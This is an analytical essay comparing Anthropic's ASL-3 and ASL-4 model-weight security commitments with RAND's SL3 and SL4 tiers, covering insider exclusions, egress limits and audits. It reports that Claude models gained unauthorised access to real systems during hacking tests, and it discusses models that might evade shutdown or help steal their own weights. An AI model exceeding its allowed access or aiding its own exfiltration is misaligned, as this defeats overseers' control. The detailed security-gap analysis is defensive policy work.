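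Habryka objected that "insiders" naturally means Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that the broader reading would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. He added that it would let Anthropic send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company without breaking the policy, because the recipient would count as an insider.

Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, but the policy refers to access to the systems that process them. He said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy's wording was different. Habryka replied that his original argument then applied again. Karnofsky's version of the exclusion does not cover a data centre employee who can reach the machine but has no permission to use the weights.

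The text supports Habryka's reading of "insider", because Anthropic attached its definition to the words "internal employees", an odd place for a rule about Amazon's staff. His case for dismissing the exclusion for about ten non-state actors is weaker. He argued that the theft would not need a novel attack chain or a zero-day, but Anthropic excludes groups capable of developing such attacks, whatever method they use. A company the size of Google could plausibly meet that description. His better objection is that if the large cloud companies qualify, it is hard to keep the list to about ten. Anthropic probably promised more than it intended, and Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. Outsiders cannot tell whether a host could actually take the weights, because Anthropic keeps the necessary details private.

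RAND's tiers are not clear on this either. A disgruntled technician at the host resembles an OC3 insider, with little money and a lot of access. A commenter on Habryka's post noted that RAND gives company employees only as an example of insider threats, so the category could include other people. Another replied that the report mentions only employees almost everywhere else. An espionage team acting on an executive's orders is harder to place. The theft might be cheap, but the host could afford an OC4 operation and already controls the building.

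The example controls suggest that RAND leaves much of this problem to SL4, the first level to include confidential computing. This technique keeps data encrypted while a machine processes it, which can hide the data from the machine's operator. A developer that followed RAND's SL3 list could therefore still be exposed to its host in the way Habryka described.

### Why Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks

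Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks because it reasoned that the model should not meaningfully help a state do harm. It could check this for weapons of mass destruction, because before keeping a model under ASL-3 it had to establish that the model was far enough below the next thresholds, including CBRN-4 for state weapons programmes. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. If that was right, a state that stole the model would have gained little for its weapons work. Anthropic would have had to reconsider the exclusion if later tests had shown otherwise.

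The reason is less convincing for other kinds of harm. In version 2.2, Anthropic had no capability threshold for cyber attacks. It planned to keep assessing whether models could enhance or automate sophisticated attacks, but had not decided what safeguards this ability would require. A model could therefore help a state's hackers without crossing any threshold that required ASL-4.

There is a similar gap for AI research. A model that can do the work of a junior researcher needs only the ASL-3 Security Standard, and Anthropic required ASL-4 security only for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. A state that stole the less capable model could run as many copies as its computers allowed, and might get a good deal of research out of them long before the ASL-4 requirement applied.

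Anthropic's tests leave some headroom in case someone steals a model in the following months and improves it until it crosses a threshold, though the company says this is very difficult to estimate. But Anthropic had in mind techniques available to a moderately resourced group without much custom infrastructure or confidential information. A leading state may have both, and it can keep a stolen copy for years while better techniques appear.

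A state might also want the weights to save its own companies much of the cost of training a comparable model. Anthropic's policy is about catastrophic harm, so it can leave ordinary competition aside. But then it is not obvious why corporate espionage teams are in scope, since they would usually steal a model to compete. The reason may be that a company's stolen copy could reach more dangerous people, but a state's copy could too.

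Defences against a capable criminal group will also stop many corporate spies, so Anthropic can include them at little extra cost. Stopping a determined state is far more expensive. This is a reasonable practical case for drawing the line where Anthropic did, but it is not the reason given in the policy.

In his replies to Habryka, Karnofsky said his main concern about models at this level was individuals or small groups of terrorists, and he thought that screening off most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat. He was giving his own view, but that standard closely resembles Anthropic's definition of ASL-2, which is meant for "most opportunistic attackers", and it falls far short of SL3.

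### What AI-assisted hacking does to both definitions

Both definitions depend on what certain kinds of attackers can do, and AI can change that quickly. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expected AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. He also warned that attackers could adopt new tools faster than defenders, who often need evaluations, approvals and coordination before changing a critical system. Defenders benefit too, and Nevo cited figures showing that the share of companies with AI-powered cybersecurity management rose from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024.

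AI gives attackers more skill for the same budget, which can change where they belong on RAND's scale. A ten-person gang with $1 million might use AI to do work that once took 100 specialists. It would match OC3 in headcount and spending but OC4 in ability. RAND describes each tier by comparison with what a team of a certain size could do, which is a reason to place the gang in OC4. A developer worried about criminals would then need SL4, even though RAND's title for SL3 mentions cybercrime syndicates.

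RAND could instead keep the gang in OC3 and raise the requirements for SL3. If AI lets the gang use a technique that was previously beyond it, the countermeasure moves from SL4 to SL3. Either way, the controls that RAND listed for SL3 in 2024 would no longer be enough against the same ten people. RAND said that the feasibility scores were estimates for the present and that its benchmarks would need adjusting.

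Anthropic's definition has a different weakness, because it relies partly on the ability to build novel attack chains to separate states and about ten other groups from everyone else. If ordinary criminal groups gain that ability through AI, they will still lack state-level resources, so Anthropic will still have promised to defend against them. That promise would become much harder to keep, even though its wording hadn't changed. If Anthropic argued instead that such groups effectively have state-level resources, the exclusions might grow from about ten to fifty, and the promise would cover fewer attackers just as more of them became dangerous.

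AI also makes it easier for an attack to be both broad and new. Tailoring an attack to one company used to take skilled people a long time, which limited how many companies a state could attack this way. With enough automation, a state could write a different attack for each of a thousand companies. The campaign as a whole would be non-targeted, but Anthropic would face an attack chain that nobody had seen before.

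The cyber abilities Anthropic was watching for included finding "novel zero-day exploit chains" and running extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions. A state that stole a model with those abilities could use it to attack Anthropic again and steal the next model, even if the first model was no help with biological weapons.

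## Insiders: the clearest gap between ASL-3 and SL3

An SL3 system should probably stop a researcher who tries to steal the model weights she works with. Anthropic dropped that promise from ASL-3 on May 14, 2025, eight days before announcing that it had activated ASL-3. The two levels still roughly match for outside attackers, but ASL-3 no longer covers some of the insiders best placed to take the weights.

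### The insiders RAND has in mind

The insiders in RAND's third attacker tier, OC3, have less money and expertise than the criminal groups in the same tier but "significant access to sensitive organization resources". Nevo and colleagues give the example of a senior member of the research team, and the definition of SL3 adds disgruntled employees. Neither passage excludes people who handle model weights, and RAND almost certainly meant to include them, since a senior researcher at an AI company may well need the weights for her work.

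The 2026 follow-up supports this reading. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define unauthorised acquisition by what happens to the information, regardless of the thief's credentials, so the definition covers an employee with legitimate access who passes a secret to an outsider. The paper covers research know-how rather than weights, but it uses the 2024 attacker tiers unchanged.

RAND's catalogue of attacks has five entries under "human intelligence". At OC3, bribery and extortion each score 4 for feasibility, which means a 60 to 80 percent chance of contributing to a theft. Access that the organisation has approved scores 2, or 20 to 40 percent. Using leverage over the organisation and planting a job candidate each score 1. No separate entry covers an employee who decides alone to steal, so the scores don't measure how likely that employee is to succeed. Each score describes the most capable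 attacker in the tier, who for bribery is presumably a criminal group with cash.

An insider might also find a poorly protected copy of the weights, or use an ordinary account to gain unauthorized permissions. RAND notes that many of its attack categories involve insider threats, and its experts generally agreed that these threats are a significant source of risk.

RAND calls reducing insider risk a "key goal" of SL3. It recommends authorising fewer people to access the weights, making them work through software that hinders copying, and adding independent layers of defence. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people is cut sharply, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND says better interfaces ease the trade-off between security and research, because researchers can then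 run experiments on a model without being able to copy it freely.

RAND's definition of SL3 requires a system that can "likely thwart" insider threats, with no exception for the insiders who have the most access. RAND adds occasional integrity tests of employees at SL4 and supervised access for everyone at SL5, but those additions are for stronger attackers.

### What Anthropic changed on May 14

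Until May 14, Anthropic counted "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, with an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The exception covered only employees who were both highly sophisticated and working for a government. ASL-3 was still supposed to stop an engineer from stealing the weights out of spite or to sell them to a criminal.

In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all state-compromised insiders and, separately, all sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3. It also defined "sophisticated" for the first time, as anyone who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or "can request" temporary access to them. Basic insiders have neither persistent nor temporary access, and Anthropic promised "robust controls" only against them.

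These definitions depend entirely on access. A former professional hacker who works in the accounts department is a basic insider if she has no access to the relevant systems, while a new engineer who knows nothing about espionage is a sophisticated insider if his job gives him persistent access. Most readers would expect the opposite from the everyday meaning of "sophisticated", and would think that Anthropic had excluded a handful of trained spies.

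The definitions also overlap. A researcher without access meets the definition of a basic insider, but if she can request access, she also meets the definition of a sophisticated insider. Anthropic probably meant her to count as sophisticated, since otherwise the wording about requests would have almost no effect.

Anthropic also did not specify whether the access has to be authorised. It must be, because otherwise a basic insider who broke into a system that processes weights would count as a sophisticated insider, and so be out of scope, as soon as the attack began to work.

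A reader could easily miss the exclusion because the policy still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope and puts the definitions in a footnote to that phrase. The term "non-state attackers" in the policy's summary doesn't reveal the exclusion either, since a disgruntled researcher is a non-state attacker.

The capability thresholds that trigger ASL-3 are the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and version 2.2. Under version 2.2, Anthropic therefore promised to protect models with the same dangerous abilities from theft by a narrower range of attackers.

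### Two employees and a bribe

A researcher who has fallen out with her managers could request temporary access to the weights for an experiment, get a colleague's approval, and then try to copy the model to a server outside the company.

This insider closely fits RAND's description. She has little money and no hacking team, but she has significant access and a grievance, so an SL3 system should probably stop her. She was also in scope for ASL-3 under version 2.1, but version 2.2 excludes her because she can request time-limited access. A successful theft by her would therefore not in itself break Anthropic's commitment on insiders.

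Suppose a sales employee who has no access to systems that process weights, and no way to request it, borrows a researcher's unlocked laptop and tries to reach the weights from there. He is a basic insider, so he is in scope for ASL-3. SL3 also covers him, even though he may lack the "significant access" that RAND describes, because it includes disgruntled employees in general and must also stop anyone weaker than the attackers it names.

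| Insider | SL3 | ASL-3 in version 2.1 | ASL-3 in version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who has no access to systems that process weights and cannot request it | Covered | In scope | In scope |
| Disgruntled researcher who can request temporary access | Covered | In scope | Out of scope |
| Disgruntled engineer with persistent access | Covered | In scope | Out of scope |
| Employee working for a leading state's intelligence service | Usually not covered, because the operation is OC4 | Out of scope if "highly sophisticated" | Out of scope |

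The May change brought ASL-3 closer to SL3 on employees who work for a state. RAND would usually class an insider recruited by a leading intelligence service as part of that service's operation, which puts the insider in OC4, so SL3 isn't meant to stop that person either. The gap concerns employees with access who act for themselves or for criminals.

It is harder to tell whether ASL-3 covers criminals who use insiders. Suppose a syndicate pays the researcher $200,000 for a copy of the weights. This is an OC3 operation, well within the $1 million limit, so SL3 should probably stop it. Anthropic includes the syndicate in ASL-3 but excludes the researcher, and it does not explain whether ASL-3 covers an attack that involves both. It lists "insider compromise" as a way for a state to target the company, but says nothing similar about criminals.

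The syndicate might instead hack the researcher's account without her knowledge. This attack is in scope because the attackers are ordinary criminals and no insider is disloyal. Anthropic still has to defend against someone who holds a researcher's credentials, even though it no longer promises to defend against the researcher. Some defences, such as a physical security key that the researcher keeps with her, work only against the hacker, but limits on copying and alarms for unusual transfers work against both. RAND likewise says that SL3's measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them.

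### How many people the exclusion covers

Anthropic did not say how many people count as sophisticated insiders. The number depends on the meaning of "systems that process model weights", which the policy does not define. The phrase could cover only the few machines that store and load the full weights, or it could include every cluster on which researchers run or fine-tune a model.

The words "can request" could widen the group further. If a company lets any engineer apply for temporary access, the group includes every engineer, even if the company rejects most applications. An open application process with strict approval may be good security, but under this definition the promise would apply to almost none of the technical staff.

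Habryka, an outsider, guesses in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic has 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, not counting cloud staff. Even 50 is above the "low tens" that the strictest of RAND's experts wanted. The comparison is loose, because those experts meant people authorised to access the weights, while Anthropic's definition also includes people who could apply for access.

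The group would be smaller on Karnofsky's reading, which counts only authorised access to the weights themselves. A researcher who uses a cluster but cannot open the weights would then still be a basic insider.

### Greenblatt's criticism

On May 23, the day after the announcement, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025). He gave no headcount, but guessed that the exclusion covers anyone who can work on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, and that this could be a high fraction of employees.

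He also doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime without meeting the old standard, because hacking an insider and using that person's access is a typical way to break in. This is a good reason to think the two promises are hard to separate, but it doesn't show that Anthropic fails to stop the hackers. The company may have kept defences that work against both threats and merely stopped promising protection against the harder one.

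Greenblatt pointed out that this also weakens oversight. Employees who know something about security can judge Anthropic's by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, but a researcher who notices that she could steal the weights no longer has a clear breach to report.

Greenblatt says Anthropic called the revision minor and gave a reason for it at each of the capability thresholds that lead to ASL-3. For weapons, Anthropic argued that theft is not much of the risk from amateurs. This is plausible, since a malicious person with an undergraduate degree is more likely to try to trick the public version of Claude than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. But the argument applies to theft by anyone, including hackers, whom Anthropic still promised to defend against. Greenblatt replied that people may steal a valuable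 model for other reasons, and it could then spread widely and reach amateurs anyway.

For AI research, Anthropic argued that the risks from a model that can do a junior researcher's job don't depend on theft. This is harder to accept, because for exactly that ability the policy requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft. Greenblatt thought such a model could help a less careful developer speed up AI research considerably. He also noted that ASL-3 has to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, and he would have preferred ASL-4 security for models with this ability.

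His criticism was narrower than its opening suggests. In the discussion that followed, he said there was a defensible case for the new standard if only the weapons threshold was at stake. He thought other companies' commitments were mostly worse, and he didn't consider temporarily weaker security for Claude Opus 4 a big deal. He also acknowledged that security against insiders can be expensive. Under a strict arrangement, whenever a researcher did anything unusual with the weights, a randomly chosen colleague would have to inspect her code and commands in detail.

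### A gap in the promise, and perhaps in practice

RAND's SL3 is meant to protect against a senior researcher with a grievance, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excludes her from ASL-3 if she can get access to "systems that process model weights". Even the narrowest reading of that phrase leaves some difference between the two standards, because somebody at the company has to have that access.

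There is much less evidence about what Anthropic did in practice. Greenblatt suspected that its defences had not met the old standard, since he saw no other obvious reason to change the standard days before the release. If so, Anthropic might briefly have been out of compliance, because its policy calls for ASL-3 security once the company cannot rule out that a model needs it. He also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or a late assessment might have found a weakness that Anthropic covered with temporary measures until the policy changed.

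The timing suggests that Anthropic doubted it could show that it was "highly protected" against its own researchers, but not that it knew they could get past its protections. Such a claim is hardest to make about people who must work with the weights, and a careful company might withdraw it while keeping every control in place. Anthropic kept its rule that a second person must authorise access to model weights, which would be pointless if it had given up on stopping insiders with access. It also committed to "further enhancing these protections" as it prepared for higher security levels, but set no date.

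So there is probably some gap in practice, but outsiders can't measure it. The change on paper matters even if the defences stayed the same, because Anthropic could later loosen a control on its researchers, perhaps to speed up their work, without breaking its promise about insiders.

The exclusion remained until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the new version commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include access and security controls. The commitment does not by itself bring the disgruntled researcher back into scope, because ASL-3 already excluded her when Anthropic made it.

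## Whether Anthropic's ASL-3 measures match RAND's SL3 measures

Many of the controls Anthropic has described for ASL-3 also appear in RAND's SL3 benchmark. But the benchmark includes strict rules on who can read the model weights and how much data can leave the machines that hold them, and Anthropic has published much less about these two areas.

### RAND's SL3 benchmark

Under RAND's benchmark, a developer at SL3 has every control from SL1 and SL2. It also keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines it doesn't share with other organisations. If it rents machines from a cloud company, it uses a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud.

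RAND's access rules are probably the hardest to follow. Authorised researchers can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read the file can easily copy it. They can instead use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, or run any code they like on a machine that releases very little data. They can also work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices. RAND limits the low-output machines to 100 people and the isolated network to 50, and lets only 20 people make copies of the weights. It also bans permanent access for anyone and all access for outside services. Many existing workflows break these rules, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside.

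Security staff check samples of how the weights are used, while automated systems look for unusual traffic. The company runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Its security team has at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. In the data centre, at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints separate the machines from any public space, and guards regularly sweep the premises for intruders and hidden devices.

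RAND wants an elite, well-funded outside team to test the system, with access to its code and an employee's login details. The developer also needs two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. If either layer fails a test, the whole system counts as having failed.

SL4 relies much less on software than SL3. The developer keeps the weights physically separate from its other systems and uses hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to limit all data leaving the systems that hold the weights. SL3 limits output only from the machines on which researchers run their own code. SL4 also adds confidential computing where it is available, two more independent security layers, and a security team of about 100 people. At least ten of them must have practical experience with state-level attackers, compared with one at SL3.

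RAND presented its lists of security measures as provisional estimates of the minimum each level requires. It was least confident in the measures specific to AI, such as detecting hostile inputs to a model.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, gives a more detailed version of SL3. It proposes 262 controls against 31 attack vectors, and a developer should be able to introduce the controls within six to twelve months. RAND adapted them from NIST 800-53, which Anthropic also uses. Anthropic's main descriptions of its ASL-3 controls are older than the 2026 paper, so the 2024 benchmark is the fairer comparison.

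### The published measures side by side

Anthropic described its measures in the October 2024 plan and the May 2025 activation report. In the table, "not stated" means that Anthropic did not describe the measure in either document, though it may still have it.

| RAND's SL3 measure | Anthropic's public statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a few centrally managed places | 2025: restricted storage locations | Partial match: no number given |
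| Machines and cloud network not shared with others | 2025: hosting partners must provide "logical separation" | Not stated for hardware |
| No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised users | 2024 plan: research tools without direct access to weights | Partial match: unclear whether this covers everyone |
| Caps of 100, 50 and 20 people for different kinds of access | No figures | Not stated |
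| No permanent access to the weights | 2025: access needs a second person's approval and expires automatically | Match |
| Strict output limits where researchers run their own code | 2025: preliminary limits on data leaving environments that hold weights | Partial match: no rate given |
| Two people approve every change to sensitive code | 2025: additional reviews on some changes; signed changes | Partial match |
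| Manual and automated monitoring of access | 2024 plan: both; 2025: automated alerts and monitoring of access to weights | Match |
| Inventory of all software | 2024 plan: comprehensive inventory through automated scanning | Match, as a plan |
| Critical updates within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems | 2024 plan: quick updates; restricted access for devices that fall behind | Partial match: no deadlines |
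| Insider threat programme with screening every six months | 2024 plan: structured insider threat programme and training | Partial match: no mention of screening |
| Security team of two dozen people or 5 percent of staff | 2025: 5.2 percent in security and "security-adjacent" roles | Partial match: team's own size not given |
| Secured data centres and regular sweeps | 2024 plan: sweeps for intruders and listening devices; 2025: layered office security | Partial match: little on data centres |
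| Outside testers with code and employee credentials | 2024 plan: outside experts simulate attacks, including by insiders; 2025: regular outside testing | Partial match: testers' access not given |
| Decoys, such as fake weights | 2024 plan: fake weights; 2025: decoys in use | Match |
| Two independent layers of security | No description of independent layers | Not stated |

The measures that clearly match are mostly controls that a careful software company might have even without model weights to protect. One of them, the use of decoys, is among the most doubtful items in the benchmark, since many of the experts RAND consulted thought decoys were ineffective. The measures that Anthropic did not describe matter more, because they limit what a thief can do after getting past the outer defences. For example, a hacker has many more accounts to try if 500 people can reach the weights than if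 50 can.

Anthropic may well have enough security staff, but its published figure of 5.2 percent doesn't show that it meets RAND's 5 percent rule, because the figure includes people in related work. For example, a company with 1,000 employees would need a security team of at least 50. If 5.2 percent of its employees did security and related work, that would be 52 people, and the team would be too small if three of them worked in related jobs outside it.

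Comparing Anthropic's total of more than 100 new controls with RAND's 262 doesn't show whether the measures match, because one organisation might count as a single control what another counts as five.

### How limits on outgoing data help

Anthropic described four of its new controls in some detail and called one of them, the limits on outgoing data, more experimental than the rest. These limits rely on model weights being large. An attacker who has broken into the right machine still has to get the weights out, and if data can leave only slowly, defenders have more time to notice.

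The time a theft takes is the amount of data stolen divided by the transfer rate. A thief may not need all of a model's weights, because a compressed copy can work nearly as well and part of a model may already be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size, or 100 gigabytes for a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte.

| Rate at which data can leave | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 100 gigabytes |
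|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, a fast connection with no special limit | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 400 kilobytes per hour, RAND's example for SL3 | 285 years | 29 years |

A limit on outflow can be useful even if it is much less strict than RAND's. If a security team were sure to notice a leak within a week, it would have to keep outflow below about 165 kilobytes per second to stop a thief from taking 100 gigabytes before then. Slower detection would require a lower limit.

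RAND suggests limiting the data that can leave in a year to less than 1 percent of the weights' size. Its example limit of 400 kilobytes per hour allows 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is 0.35 percent of the full terabyte but 3.5 percent of the 100 gigabytes that might be enough. It also suggests giving perhaps 50 researchers a quota of 1 gigabyte a month each. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 100 gigabytes in two months. That would be a remarkable break-in, but a limit for each person is still much weaker than a limit on the total.

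RAND's experts disagreed about whether limits on network traffic are worth having. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmed it. A company that sells access to a model has to let the model's answers out, so RAND suggests a separate interface for customers that accepts only text and returns only the model's output. The limits also don't stop someone who steals the disks or finds another copy of the weights on a machine without limits.

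Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" in May 2025 and gave no rate. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would struggle to take the model weights before someone noticed. This implies they weren't yet that low when it activated ASL-3. Work on the limits had already required the company to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect attacks. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on isolated networks, one of the arrangements RAND already accepts at SL3.

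### Two-party control, allowlisting and signed changes

Two-party control means that no one can access the weights alone. A hacker who takes over an engineer's account also has to persuade, deceive or hack a colleague, and each attempt gives someone a chance to notice.

If the colleague agrees and the employee can then read the weights, only the other defences can stop her from copying them. RAND forbids direct reading altogether. In 2024 Anthropic planned research tools that would not give direct access to the weights, but it did not explain in the activation report what an approved employee can see. Its definition of a sophisticated insider also includes people with persistent access to systems that process the weights, so the time limit on access may apply to the weights themselves but not to every system that uses them.

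Allowlisting lets a computer run only software that the company has approved. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program inside it should not start, even if no antivirus company has seen it before. Anthropic said that allowlisting and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices. A more skilled attacker could exploit a flaw in an approved program instead.

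Anthropic has gone further on software controls than SL3 requires. At SL3, RAND asks only for a software inventory and a ban on known problem software, and it leaves strict allowlisting to SL4. But allowlisting at SL4 requires a thorough security review of each program, and RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review. Anthropic has not said how strict its approval process is.

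Signing code changes makes it harder for an intruder to submit code under an engineer's name. The engineer signs each change with a secret key, and other people can check that the signature is hers and that nobody has altered the code since. A signature doesn't show that the code is harmless, so someone still has to review it. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code and uses Claude to help with routine ones. RAND calls for at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code and considers it critical that nobody can bypass this requirement.

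Anthropic had not closed every gap of this kind, and it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Most large companies have exceptions, such as those for old software that would otherwise stop working. But Anthropic did not say how many it had or which controls they affected. Those details matter because an exception for a machine that holds the weights is much more serious than one for a printer.

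### Who decides whether the measures are enough

Anthropic's phrase "highly protected" seems stricter than RAND's "can likely thwart". A system that stops 60 percent of serious attempts could meet RAND's standard in the ordinary sense of "likely", but few people would call it highly protected. However, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company meets its own standard, and the company wants to release the model.

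Neither level has a recognised certificate. Anthropic's general security certifications required audits, but those audits don't establish whether ten skilled criminals could steal the weights. In its SL3 benchmark, RAND asks developers to adopt the measures from CMMC 2.0 Level 3, a US defence certification, but doesn't ask them to go through the assessment.

Anthropic also had outside auditors examine its initial design for the ASL-3 controls. The auditors suggested important improvements, which is some evidence that they looked closely. Anthropic did not name them or publish their findings, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problems were or whether the company fixed them all. An audit of a design also can't show how well the controls work in practice. Anthropic planned further outside reviews and simulated attacks to assess that.

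Even good tests would give only limited evidence that a system meets SL3. If a system has a 50 percent chance of stopping each attack by a team at the top of OC3, and the attacks are independent, it will stop three in a row one time in eight. Three failed attacks are therefore fairly weak evidence. Five would be much better evidence, because the same system would stop five in a row only about 3 percent of the time. But at RAND's limit of $1 million per operation, five attacks could cost $5 million, and the company would need new tests as its systems changed.

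Independent certification would need a detailed standard and someone with the authority to check compliance. Detailed standards are beginning to appear, including RAND's 262 controls for SL3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for the highest level. In a separate report, RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce their security standards and what AI developers and the US government could learn from them.

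### Outside review and security updates in 2026

Anthropic has since given outsiders a larger role in checking its claims about risk. Since February 2026, its policy has required regular Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. A reviewer could question the company's account of its security, but might not test whether anyone can steal the weights.

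The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the new policy depended mainly on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time and has promised only to work towards full public review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes less than a page to weight security in the part on models acting against the company's wishes. It discusses weight security there among the measures for blocking harmful actions by models inside the company.

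Anthropic also admitted to a security failure that summer. During hacking tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and describes plans for an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The incidents were not thefts of weights and don't show that the ASL-3 controls failed, but they do show that a company can have a rule about isolation and still rely on a partner that has set up the system wrongly. The same mistake on a machine that held weights could give a thief a way to send them out over the internet.

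In November, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

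## ASL-4 and SL4

Anthropic sketched ASL-4 in 2023, tied two capability thresholds to it in 2025, and abandoned the unfinished definition in February 2026. RAND's definition of SL4 has not changed since 2024, so any comparison is between a fixed definition and a series of statements about what Anthropic intended ASL-4 to be.

### The 2023 sketch

Anthropic (2023) ended its first policy with some early thoughts on ASL-4, and warned that the final version would probably look very different. It guessed that ASL-4 would apply once AI models became the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. A model might also need ASL-4 if its weights would greatly help a malicious AI development programme, or if it could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

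Anthropic wanted security that would make theft "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if a significant number of employees and the model itself helped the thief. Possible measures included rooms that meet the US intelligence community's standards for secret work, software protection fit for top-secret material, confidential computing, and expert testers with access to privileged internal accounts. Security would have to exceed that of the strongest technology companies of the day, which Anthropic expected to require new research and several years of planning.

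Anthropic also wanted automated checks on every use of the model, inside and outside the company, for attempts to copy out the weights. An alarm would trigger a shutdown. It wanted external audits to support its claims about these measures, which is stronger proof than ASL-3 requires.

### Whether the sketch is nearer SL4 or SL5

Anthropic wrote about how much a theft would cost the attacker, while RAND defines its levels by the size of the operation that a system should stop. The two can be compared by asking how expensive theft must be to deter a state. Nevo estimated that stealing a frontier model saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND's ceiling for a standard operation by a leading state is $10 million, so theft would still be worth the money if a system stopped nothing larger. Deterring a state on cost would require a defence that holds against operations costing hundreds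 of millions, which belong in OC5, the tier for SL5.

This calculation is rough. RAND's budgets leave out the tools and access that a state already has, and a state that gets caught also faces diplomatic trouble and the exposure of its techniques. These factors might make theft unattractive at a lower budget. But a government might want a model for military reasons and value it at far more than the cost of training one.

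The sketch's treatment of insiders also points towards SL5. RAND doesn't call for everyone's access to be supervised until SL5. Requiring a colleague to approve each request offers little protection if a significant number of employees are helping the thief, because the colleague may be one of them.

Overall, Anthropic's ASL-4 sketch is closer to SL5 than SL4, although its list of measures fits SL4 better. Confidential computing, one of the most specific measures, first appears in RAND's benchmark at SL4. But Anthropic presented the list as examples and expected to need techniques that did not yet exist, so its intended result deserves more weight than the list.

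It also covers a case that RAND's definitions don't mention, in which a model helps someone steal its own weights. Such a model resembles an insider, but it may work much faster than a person and may run in thousands of copies.

In *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay, an Anthropic researcher gave the personal view that ASL-4 should meet a lower bar, stopping "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks". This is close to RAND's line between SL4 and SL5.

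### "State-level adversaries" in 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic set out in version 2.1 of its policy which capability thresholds would require more than ASL-3. It kept these passages in version 2.2, which defines the thresholds in an appendix. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. It reaches AI R&D-5 if AI progress speeds up so much that one year brings what used to take two. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold meant growth of about 1,000-fold in one year.

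Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 for CBRN-4 and promised details in a future update. For AI R&D-5, it required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which it said would protect against theft of model weights by "state-level adversaries". It added that it might need a higher standard.

Anthropic did not define "state-level adversaries", and the phrase could fit either SL4, which covers a state's ordinary operations, or SL5, which covers a leading state's top-priority operations. Anthropic's remark about a higher standard suggests that ASL-4 corresponded to SL4, because a standard above SL5 would have almost no additional attackers to stop.

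This is the best evidence in the 2025 policy for matching ASL-4 with SL4, but it is still an inference from one short remark. The higher standard might have required better proof, or more protection against insiders, while covering the same outside attackers.

CBRN-4 makes the match between ASL-4 and SL4 less certain. Anthropic worried that a model could help moderately resourced state programmes. A government that needs such help may not be a leading hacking power, and stopping it from stealing the model might take less than SL4. But a stronger state could steal the model and pass it on, so Anthropic couldn't safely plan for the weaker government alone.

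In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for its thresholds were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning" and said it would advocate for the whole industry to adopt them.

A footnote in the same policy, however, allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic's models would add little to the total risk. If Anthropic lowered its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Nine months later, Anthropic rebuilt the policy around similar reasoning.

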